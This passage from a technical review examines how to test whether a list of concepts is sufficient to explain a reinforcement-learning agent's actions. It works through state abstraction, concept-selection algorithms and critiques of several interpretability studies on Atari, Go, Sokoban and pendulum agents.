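The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities at o and the average for observations with the same factor values. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. The whole expression is therefore zero exactly when the policy gives the same action probabilities for any two observations that have nonzero probability and share the same factor values.

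Suppose the list for the reliable robot contains only the signal. On red, the robot always stops, so the divergence is zero. On green, it always stops if a pedestrian is ahead and always drives on if not, while the average over these two cases gives each action a probability of 1/2. The divergence is therefore 1 bit in both cases. Green occurs half the time, so the list leaves out 0.5 bits on average, as before.

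Predictive and causal sufficiency differ only in which observations have some chance of occurring. For the list "lamp on" and "pedestrian ahead", the formula gives zero on the original street, because the lamp is never lit when the signal is green. If a tester sets the lamp by coin toss, that combination does occur, and the formula gives 0.5 bits. A list is causally sufficient over a range of situations if the formula gives zero when every observation in that range has a nonzero probability.

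The average divergence can be small even when the list fails badly in a few scenes. Suppose one in a thousand of the green, clear scenes contains a roadworks barrier, and the robot stops for it. The divergence in those scenes is almost 10 bits, but because they are rare, the list leaves out only 0.003 bits on average, about 0.35% of the action entropy. An engineer should therefore also look at the scenes with the largest divergences, since those scenes show which factor is missing.

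### Keeping the best action or keeping every action's value

Grouping observations by their factor values is a kind of state abstraction, which treats all the states in a group as one. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use abstraction to make a problem small enough to solve. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman defined five types, which differ in what the states in a group must have in common. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the definitions, from strictest to loosest:

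- the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group, for every action;
- the same value for every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards;
- the same value for every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards;
- the same best action, with the same value;
- the same best action.

An action's value is the future reward the agent can expect after taking it. Any abstraction that satisfies one of these definitions also satisfies the looser ones.

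The choice of what to preserve can change which factors are required. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe a grid world where each state has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, so preserving the value of every action requires X, Y and the colour. The best policy never takes that action, so X and Y are enough to preserve the best action and its value. X alone is enough if only the best action must be preserved.

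The loosest type is enough to explain behaviour if the agent's own action probabilities replace the best action. If an agent in this grid world always takes the best action, X explains everything it does. Adding the colour would make the explanation longer without making it more accurate.

Researchers who design agents distrust this loosest type. Walsh and colleagues report that an agent that learns or plans using only X can end up with a worse policy. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (Cao and Zhou, 2024) states that the abstraction guarantees only that an optimal policy can be written in terms of the groups, not that an agent can learn it from them. This limitation doesn't matter for explaining an agent that has finished learning, because its policy already exists and the factors only need to be able to express it. The closest precedent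 is probably work by Cobo and colleagues, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* describes as building groups that predict what a demonstrator will do.

Cao and Zhou propose keeping the differences between the values of actions. This discards anything that raises or lowers every action's value equally, such as weather that delays a delivery whatever the robot does. The difference between two actions' values is also the reward lost by choosing the worse one, so it would help someone judge whether stopping was a close decision.

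An abstraction can be smaller still if it only has to fit the states that a particular policy visits. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a policy that always moves right along an infinite chain, where the whole task can be reduced to one state. The corresponding list of explanatory factors is empty because the action never varies.

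### Selecting concepts for a good policy

Raman and colleagues use state abstraction to choose concepts that let an agent act well. Their score for a list, the largest gap in action values between states it can't tell apart, is the abstraction error ε. The gap between two states is the Q-distance,

D(s,s′) = max_a |Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)|.

From any starting state, the best policy that uses only the list loses at most

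2ε / (1 − γ)²

in expected future reward. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Raman and colleagues take this bound from Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives it with the largest possible reward as an extra factor.

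The bound can be far larger than the actual loss, as an example from Raman and colleagues shows. An agent moves around a ring of four positions and receives a reward of 1 for each step that it starts at position 1 or 3. If it knows only whether its position is even, it can earn 9.5 on average, which is the best possible. If it knows only whether its position is a multiple of 3, it earns 9.1, because it can't tell position 1, where it should stay, from position 2, where it should move. Both figures are consistent with a discount factor of 0.9. With that discount factor, the abstraction error of "multiple of 3" is 1.9 and the bound on the loss is 380, but the actual loss is never more than 0.9 and no policy can earn more than 10.

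Their algorithm, decision-relevant selection (DRS), works in three steps:

1. Train a policy without concepts and estimate the value of each action.
2. Sample states from the policy's runs and calculate the Q-distance of every pair.
3. Choose k concepts that minimise the total Q-distance of the pairs they fail to separate. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs where the policy takes different actions.

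Raman and colleagues prove that a version of DRS finds the smallest abstraction error possible with k concepts. That version drops the 75% requirement and has to separate pairs in order of their Q-distance. Enforcing this order lowered the reward in one environment, so their experiments use a version that doesn't enforce it, and the guarantee doesn't cover that version.

Finding the best k concepts is NP-hard, even with perfect concept detectors and known action values. The proof starts from the known hard problem of choosing k sets to cover items with the greatest total weight. Each item becomes a pair of states that require opposite actions, and each set becomes a concept that tells apart the two states in each of its items' pairs. An agent's expected reward for a pair is the item's full weight if it can tell the states apart and half the weight if it can't. Choosing the best concepts would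 therefore solve the covering problem. In practice, the algorithm ran in under ten minutes on every environment. Pong had 228 candidate concepts, but only 1,951 combinations of them occurred in 200,000 steps.

The experiments covered balancing a pole (CartPole), fetching a key to open a door (MiniGrid), two Atari games and simulated insulin dosing. They compared DRS, which chose a quarter of the available concepts, with three simpler methods: choosing at random, choosing the concepts that vary most, and choosing those that best account for differences in action values. The table gives DRS's lead in reward over the best alternative. For the last column, the experimenters deliberately undertrained most of the detectors and policies, then corrected half the concepts while the agent was running.

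| Environment | Lead with perfect detectors | Lead after correcting half the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | none; DRS did worse | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Insulin dosing | 44% | not tested |

A variant called DRS-log allows for detector errors. If a detector is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, two states that differ in the concept get different outputs only 90.5% of the time. In CartPole, the reward with three concepts and 95%-accurate detectors was 77 on a scale of 0 to 100. Using only two concepts limited the reward to 38, and using 85%-accurate detectors limited it to 43.

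Raman and colleagues also compared DRS with human choices on a set of bird photographs, for which earlier researchers had picked 112 of 312 concepts by hand. DRS picked the same 112, and with only 80 concepts it came within 0.6% of the performance of the full 112. But selecting the concepts that vary most also produced the same 112, so this test gives little support to decision-relevance in particular.

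None of these results shows that the selected concepts explain the policy that DRS started from. The 75% requirement comes closest to showing this. If it were 100%, and the sample included every state in the stated range, any two states with the same concept values would lead to the same action, so the concepts would be complete for a deterministic policy. At 75%, the concepts can fail to distinguish up to a quarter of the pairs of states in which the policy acts differently. That may suit a designer who wants a high reward from few concepts, but it could leave much of the original policy's behaviour unexplained.

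### Minimal lists are not unique

A complete factor set can include factors that don't affect the action, so it makes sense to remove them. In graphical models, a Markov blanket of the action is a set of variables that, once known, make all the others useless for predicting it. A Markov boundary is a blanket that stops being one if any variable is removed, which makes it the predictive counterpart of a minimal factor set.

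In recordings of the delivery robot, the action has two Markov boundaries, "signal, pedestrian" and "lamp, pedestrian". If an agent needed ten factors and each had a perfect copy, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, boundaries. The boundary is guaranteed to be unique if every combination of the variables' values has nonzero probability, but perfect copies make some combinations impossible.

The obvious test of whether a factor is needed also fails when factors are copies of each other. A factor passes this test if two observations differ only in that factor and lead to different actions. The signal and the lamp always change together, so no two recorded observations differ in only one of them. The test would discard both and keep only "pedestrian ahead", which isn't sufficient. Cao and Zhou use a similar test to define which parts of a state are relevant, so they show that the relevant parts suffice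 only under the added condition that the parts of a state can vary independently.

Removing factors one at a time avoids this mistake. An engineer starts with a complete list, drops a factor, checks whether the remaining list is still complete, and puts the factor back if it isn't. One pass is enough, since adding factors to a complete list can't make it incomplete. But which factors remain can depend on the order in which the engineer tries to drop them. In the recordings, an engineer who tries to drop the signal first will end up with the lamp.

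Setting the lamp independently of the signal leaves "signal, pedestrian" as the only boundary. When nobody can intervene, recordings from different places may help. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Peters and colleagues that looks for features whose relationship to an outcome stays the same across environments. On a second street where the lamp runs on a timer, the signal would still predict the robot's stops, but the lamp would not.

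No experiment can separate factors that are linked by definition. For the warehouse robot, "exactly one lamp lit" is a complete list, and so is "first lamp lit, second lamp lit". The engineer can't remove a factor from either list without making it incomplete, so both are minimal, although one is twice as long. The choice between them depends on which is easier for people to understand.

Unlike a list of named factors, the coarsest grouping of observations that determines the action probabilities is unique. It puts two observations in the same group whenever they lead to the same action probabilities. For the reliable delivery robot, the two groups are the two values of "should stop", so the grouping does not explain why the robot stops.

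### Verifying and refuting completeness

One pair of observations with equal factor values but different action probabilities is enough to refute a claim of completeness. Verifying the claim requires ruling out every such pair in the stated range.

It is sometimes possible to show that a factor set is complete. The signal, pedestrian and lamp have only eight combinations, so a tester could try them all. An engineer can also prove completeness from the policy itself if it is a short program or a small decision tree. A bottleneck agent's estimates are complete by design. For a neural network that acts on camera images, there are far too many possible observations to test them all.

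Random testing can easily miss a rare counterexample. If one in a thousand green, clear scenes contains a roadworks barrier, a tester who samples 300 such scenes will see no barrier 74% of the time. A deliberate search is a stricter test, in which the tester or a program looks for changes that alter the action but not the factors. If the search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

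For a network that outputs probabilities, a list of factors is almost certainly not exactly complete. Two images with the same factor values might give stopping probabilities of 0.931 and 0.930, and even that difference would show that the list is incomplete. Abel and colleagues similarly point out that abstractions are of little use if they merge only identical situations. A workable claim therefore includes a tolerance, for instance that no action's probability differs by more than 0.05 between observations with equal factors. A tolerance also reduces the number of runs needed when the tester can only watch what the agent does. Distinguishing a stopping probability of 0.90 from one of 0.89 takes roughly 15,000 runs of each observation, while distinguishing 0.9 from 0.1 takes a handful.

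A counterexample also needs checking, because a detector may have misread one of the scenes, the agent may have remembered different things in each, or one of the scenes may lie outside the stated range. If the checks rule these out, the difference between the two observations suggests what to add to the list, such as "barrier ahead". Repeating this could eventually produce a list that nobody can follow, and the engineer would then have to accept a narrower range or a larger tolerance.

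## Results on trained agents

Studies of trained agents have tested different parts of the claim that a list of factors explains an action. Some show that the factors predict the action, others show that changing a factor changes the action, and very few show that nothing outside the list affects it. Lu and colleagues made an early attempt to find an agent's factors by combining the causal model with information measures.

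### A mask for each source of reward

The method requires a task with several sources of reward. In the Atari game Gopher, for example, a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling one of its holes. In MsPacman the agent earns 0.25 for a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for a ghost. The agent estimates the future reward from each source separately and takes the action with the highest total.

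With α for the causal factors and β for the non-causal ones, the causal model described earlier has three equations with independent noise terms:

- State := f_S(α, β, U_S)
- Action := f_A(α, U_A)
- Reward := f_R(α, Action, U_R)

Each source of reward i has its own subset of the causal factors, α_i. To find it, a neural network produces a mask, a grid of weights that keeps some parts of the encoded screen and suppresses the rest. Lu and colleagues set three requirements for what the masks keep, each with a training objective:

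- Sufficiency: the factors contain everything needed to predict the reward. Training minimises ‖Σ_i R_i(α_i, a) − r‖, where R_i predicts the reward from source i and r is the total reward received.
- Sparseness: the factors contain little else. Training maximises Σ_i H(s|α_i), the uncertainty about the state s for someone who sees only α_i.
- Orthogonality: different sources have different factors. Training minimises the sum of I(α_i;α_j) over all pairs of sources.

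Because the state determines α_i, H(s|α_i) equals H(s) − H(α_i), so the sparseness objective favours factors with low entropy. In practice, training penalises the total weight of the mask.

Another objective keeps α independent of β, the displayed score in the Atari games. The experimenters alter each screen by blending part of its Fourier transform with that of a screen without the score, then train the encoder to give nearly the same output for the original and altered screens.

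They class the score as non-causal because it has no role in the game, but whether an agent responds to it depends on the agent's policy. In an agent trained without masks, a saliency map for the hole-filling reward highlighted the scoreboard. If that agent responded to the score, the score was a cause of its actions.

The method has two variants. In R-Mask, the masks learn to predict the reward while the agent chooses its actions from the full screen, so the sufficiency objective concerns the reward, not the action. In Q-Mask, the agent estimates the value of each action from the masked screen alone.

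Q-Mask's factors seem sufficient for the action by construction, but with two gaps. The network computes each mask from the whole screen, so a change in a hidden area can alter the mask and therefore the action. Each cell of the encoded screen also summarises a 36 by 36 pixel patch of the 84 by 84 screen, so even a small mask can let through information about a large area.

### What the agreement rates imply

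Lu and colleagues tested R-Mask by measuring how often the agent chose the same action from the masked screen as from the full one. They compared R-Mask with R-Mask Lite, which lacks the sparseness and orthogonality terms. In the table, "mask weight" is the proportion of the state that the masks keep.

| Game | Version | Agreement rate | Mask weight | Orthogonality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | R-Mask | 84.58% | 0.106 | 9.43 |
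| Gopher | R-Mask Lite | 79.92% | 0.488 | 2.8 |
| MsPacman | R-Mask | 65.75% | 0.435 | −8.449 |
| MsPacman | R-Mask Lite | 88.16% | 0.932 | 32.74 |

A mask that keeps everything has an agreement rate of 100%, so the rates mean little without the mask weights. The Gopher result is more impressive because the action chosen with R-Mask matched the full-screen action more often than with the Lite version, even though R-Mask kept about a fifth as much of the state. In MsPacman, the Lite version kept 93% of the state, but the action still changed in 12% of cases.

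Mask weight is also an imperfect measure of how much information gets through. Q-Mask's weight in MsPacman was 0.00034, yet the agent scored 19.75, compared with 29.94 for its Lite version. Multiplying every feature by 0.00034 would give the same weight without removing any information, because the next layer could scale them back up.

The orthogonality scores are hard to interpret because higher is better according to the table's caption but worse according to the text. Under either reading, the added terms improved the score in one game and worsened it in the other. The paper also describes the score as the overlap between masks, but its formula adds the sizes of two masks and subtracts their overlap, which gives the total area they cover. Neither the overlap nor the total area can be negative.

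The paper reports agreement rates but no explained share. Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty, but that limit depends on the number of actions, which the paper doesn't give for Gopher. The paper names six actions, and an Atari joystick with one button allows at most 18. With 84.58% agreement, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.98 bits for six actions and 1.25 bits for 18. If all the actions were equally common, the masked screen would explain at least 62% of the action entropy for six actions and 70% for 18.

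The guaranteed share could still be zero if the agent took one action 84.58% of the time. There is also no useful upper limit, because the masked screen might determine every action while the agent's own network, which was trained on full screens, might process it incorrectly.

Lu and colleagues also relate the agreement rate to entropy, but their inequality gives only a lower bound on the remaining uncertainty. For Gopher, this bound is −log₂ 0.8458, or 0.24 bits. Guaranteeing a minimum explained share requires an upper bound.

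The comparison is also a weak test of causal sufficiency. It keeps the factors and suppresses everything else in the observation, so it tests the factors against only one setting of the rest. The game never produces that setting, so the agent could change its action simply because the input is unfamiliar.

### A task with known factors

Lu and colleagues also tested both variants on a small task where they knew the right masks. An agent on a 4 by 4 grid earns 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for landing on a monster. It observes six numbers, which are its own coordinates and those of the monster and the treasure. The ideal treasure mask keeps the coordinates of the agent and the treasure, and the ideal monster mask keeps those of the agent and the monster.

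The average deviation from the ideal masks was 0.507 for Q-Mask and 1.913 for R-Mask, where a score below 1 counts as good. R-Mask's treasure mask kept some of the monster's coordinates. The two agents performed almost equally well, with average returns of 1.97 for Q-Mask and 2 for R-Mask.

The task tests whether a method matches factors to the right reward, but not whether it excludes factors that don't affect the action, because the two ideal masks together keep all six coordinates. Adding an irrelevant number to the observation, such as a displayed score, would have tested for exclusion too.

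### Critical states

People mostly want explanations for choices that matter, so Lu and colleagues concentrate on critical states, where the best action is clearly better than the next best. They measure the gap as

C(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − second-highest Q(s,a),

and call a state critical if the best value exceeds the second by 10% or 15%. They also consider states in which the agent receives a reward.

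In one critical state in Gopher, moving left had a value of 1.565, and moving left while striking had 1.216. Moving left without striking was 0.396 better for the gopher reward and 0.047 worse for the hole-filling reward, so the preference came from the gopher reward. The mask for that reward highlighted the farmer and the gopher. The researchers concluded that the agent was running towards the gopher to strike it when it emerged, but acknowledged that such interpretations are partly subjective. Moving the gopher and seeing whether the farmer still ran left would have tested this interpretation directly.

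A percentage threshold depends on the zero point of the value scale. Two actions worth 10 and 9.5 differ by about 5%, but subtracting 9 from both leaves 1 and 0.5, a difference of 100%, even though the agent's choice is the same. Restricting measurement to critical states should raise agreement rates above those in ordinary play, because small errors rarely reverse the clear preferences in these states. An explained share for critical states would need the action entropy in those states as its baseline.

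### Unnamed concepts in Go and Breakout

The Go agent in *Prism* chooses its moves from a concept alone. The experimenters first train an ordinary agent on a 7 by 7 board and freeze the part of its network that encodes the position. They sort the encoded positions into 64 clusters and treat each cluster as a concept. A new policy then learns to play from the cluster's number.

The concept is therefore sufficient by construction, with one exception. In an experiment that transferred a policy between agents, concepts were matched incorrectly, and according to the paper the policy then chose one fixed action regardless of the board. Yet the agent won 97.2% of games that lasted 48.9 moves on average. It can't have played the same point every time, so the program presumably excludes illegal moves before the policy chooses. If so, the factors that determine the action are the concept and the set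 of legal moves.

The overwriting and suppression experiments described earlier tested how much concepts influence the agent's play. Overwriting the concept changed the move in 69.4% of trials, but the rate varied widely between positions, with a median of 80%. Suppressing the most common concept, which was active in 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 points, while suppressing the most important one lowered it by 48.2 points.

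These results don't show that people can understand the concepts. The concepts have numbers instead of names, and they depend on the random starting point of the clustering. Across three starting points, the normalised mutual information between the resulting groupings was 0.587, where 1 would mean identical groupings. Each grouping could support a policy whose actions it suffices to explain, so the same Go agent could receive several different explanations.

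The concepts also explain the new policy, not the agent that supplied the encoder. The two had similar win rates, 99.1% and 98.5%, but two strong players can win equally often with different moves. Measuring how often they choose the same move would show how far the concepts account for the original agent's choices.

The same method failed on the Atari game Breakout, where the results come closest to measuring the share of action entropy that the concepts explain. A policy that saw only the concept was trained to imitate the original agent, so its loss is the log loss of a decoder predicting the agent's action from the concept. The loss stayed at about 1.11 nats, or 1.60 bits, which *Prism* describes as roughly the entropy of the actions. If so, the 64 concepts explained almost none of that entropy. The reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, no better than random play.

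The paper also equates 1.11 nats with log 4, the entropy of four equally common actions, but log 4 is 1.39 nats. If the actions were equally common, the concepts would explain 20% of the action entropy. Calculating the actual share requires the agent's action frequencies.

*Prism* attributes the failure to the ball's speed and direction. Frames in the same cluster can look alike but require opposite moves because the ball is travelling in different directions. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests adding the ball's direction to the list, which the experiment didn't try. The failure therefore shows that these clusters leave out something important, but it doesn't show that concepts in general can't explain how an agent plays Breakout.

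### Concepts that agents in a team share

The team agents in *Escaping Local Views* also act on concepts alone. Each agent summarises its observations and past actions in a set of concept slots. A second network combines the concepts of all the agents into a summary of the whole situation, z, which determines how much weight each concept receives. The value of an action for agent i is

Q_i = w · Σ_k (α_k + β_k) c_k + b,

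where c_k is a concept, α_k is its weight given z, and β_k is its weight in combination with teammates' concepts. (These α and β are unrelated to the causal and non-causal factors above.)

For a fixed set of weights, each concept makes a separate, easily read contribution to the value. But the weights depend on z, which depends on every agent's concepts. If a teammate's concept changes, an agent may act differently even though its own concepts are the same. Sufficiency therefore holds by construction only for the concepts of the whole team together.

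The training also rewards concepts from which a decoder can reconstruct the agent's observation, which makes this kind of sufficiency less informative. If the reconstruction were perfect, the concepts would contain the whole observation and be as trivially complete as a list containing only the camera image. The proofs in the paper's appendix on concept sufficiency concern information about the observation and the game state, and do not bound the information about the action.

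The experiments mainly measure how well the team plays. With only 8 concepts, performance dropped sharply on a difficult StarCraft map. Using 24 concepts worked better on complex maps and made little difference on small ones. These results show how many concepts the agents need to play well, but they don't show which concepts determine an action.

The evidence about individual actions comes from one recorded game. A concept associated with a particular enemy became more active as the team began a counter-attack, but this is only a correlation. One agent's dependence on its two teammates was 0.502 and 0.498 at the start of the game, and its dependence on one of them was 0.541 when that teammate later chased an enemy. This is still close to an even split, although the researchers describe it as a clear asymmetry. Overwriting the teammate's concepts would show whether the teammate affected the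 agent's choice.

### A game with hidden rules

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent playing a game in which they knew what the agent had to work out. The agent clears nine objects from a board by placing each in one of four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines the right bucket for each shape, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. A triangle, for example, belongs in bucket 3 under one rule and bucket 2 under the other. A good player tries one rule and switches if the game rejects the first move.

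The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's internal activations. This network rewrites the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. The researchers looked for features that were active mainly when the agent chose a particular shape or bucket. For each choice, they grouped the features that predicted that choice correctly at least 80% of the time, and counted the group as active if any of its features was active. Recall is how often the group was active when the agent made that choice, and precision is how often the agent made that choice when the group was active.

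| Concepts | Recall | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

The perfect recall for buckets overstates how well a group predicts the agent's choice. If the agent used each bucket a quarter of the time, a group with these average figures would be active in 49% of decisions. Knowing whether the group was active would remove 40% of the uncertainty about whether the agent chose its bucket.

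The larger problem is that the chosen shape and bucket are parts of the action. Explaining a move by a "bucket 3" feature is like explaining the delivery robot's stop by "should stop". The autoencoder's training also encourages such features, because it includes a term for predicting the scores the agent gives to its possible actions.

The factor "the first move was rejected" would explain more, since a rejection means the agent should switch rules. Tan and colleagues found similar features, including one that was active at the start of an episode when the agent put circles in bucket 1, a guess that succeeded about half the time. But this feature also combines an action with a circumstance, and the researchers didn't change any feature to see how the agent would respond.

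The study therefore tested only how well the agent's features predict parts of its action. The game would suit a test of sufficiency because its rules depend only on shape. A tester could change colours and positions while keeping the shapes and the history of rejections fixed. The tester would have to record each action as a shape and a bucket, because moving an object changes the coordinates that the agent selects.

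### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested both prediction and influence. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. It was not given a model of the game or a planning procedure. They proposed two concepts for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either concept can also take the value "never".

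They first trained linear probes, simple decoders that predict these concepts from the agent's activations. A probe for one square had only 160 parameters, so it could compute little of a plan itself. The probes predicted the agent's future behaviour far better than similar probes given only the board. This shows that the agent represents something like a plan, but not that it follows the plan.

To test whether the probe's directions influence the agent's behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and also added a direction that pointed along the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran 200 levels of each type and compared the results with those for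 random directions of similar size.

| Layer of the network | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence of influence, because the agent completed a different solution, not just a different move. The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between random probes, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the activations on the short route, whatever the direction.

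The experiment didn't test sufficiency. A test would need to keep the plan fixed for every square, change the rest of the agent's internal state, and check that its moves stayed the same. The plan is also a different kind of factor from "signal red". It explains the next move by the moves the agent plans to make later, but not why the agent chose that plan for that board.

A complete list of factors must include the agent's memory as well as features of the current board. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for its first five steps, the board didn't change, but the plan that the probes read from its activations became more accurate, and the agent solved some levels that it otherwise failed. It must therefore act differently on the same board depending on how long it has had to compute.

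### From actions to rewards

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ask why a policy succeeds or fails. They add a small random shift to each of the agent's actions and record the episode's total reward, Y. Their method then learns a summary, τ, that condenses all the states and actions into a single number Z, the proposed cause of the reward. It also learns a second summary, ω, that condenses all the shifts into a single intervention on Z.

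The summaries should be consistent with each other. Making the shifts i in the detailed system and then summarising the result should give the same probabilities as making the intervention ω(i) in the simple model:

P(Y, Z | shifts i) = P_simple(Y, Z | ω(i)).

Suppose an agent acts twice, and ω = 2δ₁ + δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the shifts in the first and second actions. Shifting the first action by 1 must then have the same effect on the reward as shifting the second by 2. If the equation holds exactly, knowing ω(i) is enough to know how the shifts change the reward's probabilities. This is a form of causal sufficiency for the reward rather than the action.

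Kekić and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, at most one pair of summaries can satisfy the equation exactly, apart from changes of scale and starting point, which avoids the problem of rival minimal lists. The proof assumes that noise adds to each variable instead of interacting with it, and that the equation holds for shifts of every state and action. In the experiments on agents, the researchers shifted only the actions and minimised the mismatch, but weren't guaranteed to remove it, so the theorem doesn't show that those explanations are unique. On ten artificial systems that met the assumptions, the method found the known solution.

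The method revealed some faults in trained agents. One policy for swinging a pendulum upright earned more reward when it swung clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. A comparison of episodes that started on each side confirmed this. For a second policy, the learned ω indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would raise the reward. Recordings showed the pendulum repeatedly tipping over in the positive direction, which more negative torque would oppose.

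With a simulated table tennis robot, the method linked low rewards to swinging the arm forward too early. It also found that the robot struggled more with balls near the outside edge of the table or the net, and the positions of 400 missed balls supported this. Shifting the robot's actions changes the timing of its swing but can't affect the ball's flight before contact, so the finding about difficult balls, unlike the one about timing, comes from ordinary differences between shots.

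None of this shows what the robot responds to. A late swing may lose points whether the robot misjudged the ball's speed or ignored it. The method could address this because the target can be any single number. For example, an engineer could use the delivery robot's braking force as the target and shift features of the scene instead of the actions.

### What each study tested

| Work | Prediction of the action | Influence on the action | Sufficiency for the action |
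|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, R-Mask | agreement of 84.58% and 65.75% | not tested separately | one setting of the rest |
| Lu and colleagues, Q-Mask | no agreement rate | not tested | by construction, if the masks stay fixed |
| *Prism* | loss near action entropy in Breakout | 69.4% of overrides in Go | by construction, given the legal moves |
| *Escaping Local Views* | not tested | not tested | by construction, for the whole team's concepts |
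| Tan and colleagues | features identify parts of the action | not tested | not tested |
| Bush and colleagues | probes predict later moves | up to 98.8% of interventions | not tested |
| Kekić and colleagues | not tested | not tested; actions influence reward | not tested; approximate for reward |

The selected concepts also suffice, by construction, to explain the actions of the agents that Raman and colleagues restrict to those concepts. The R-Mask, hidden-rule and Sokoban agents are not restricted this way, so whether concepts suffice to explain their actions is still an open question.
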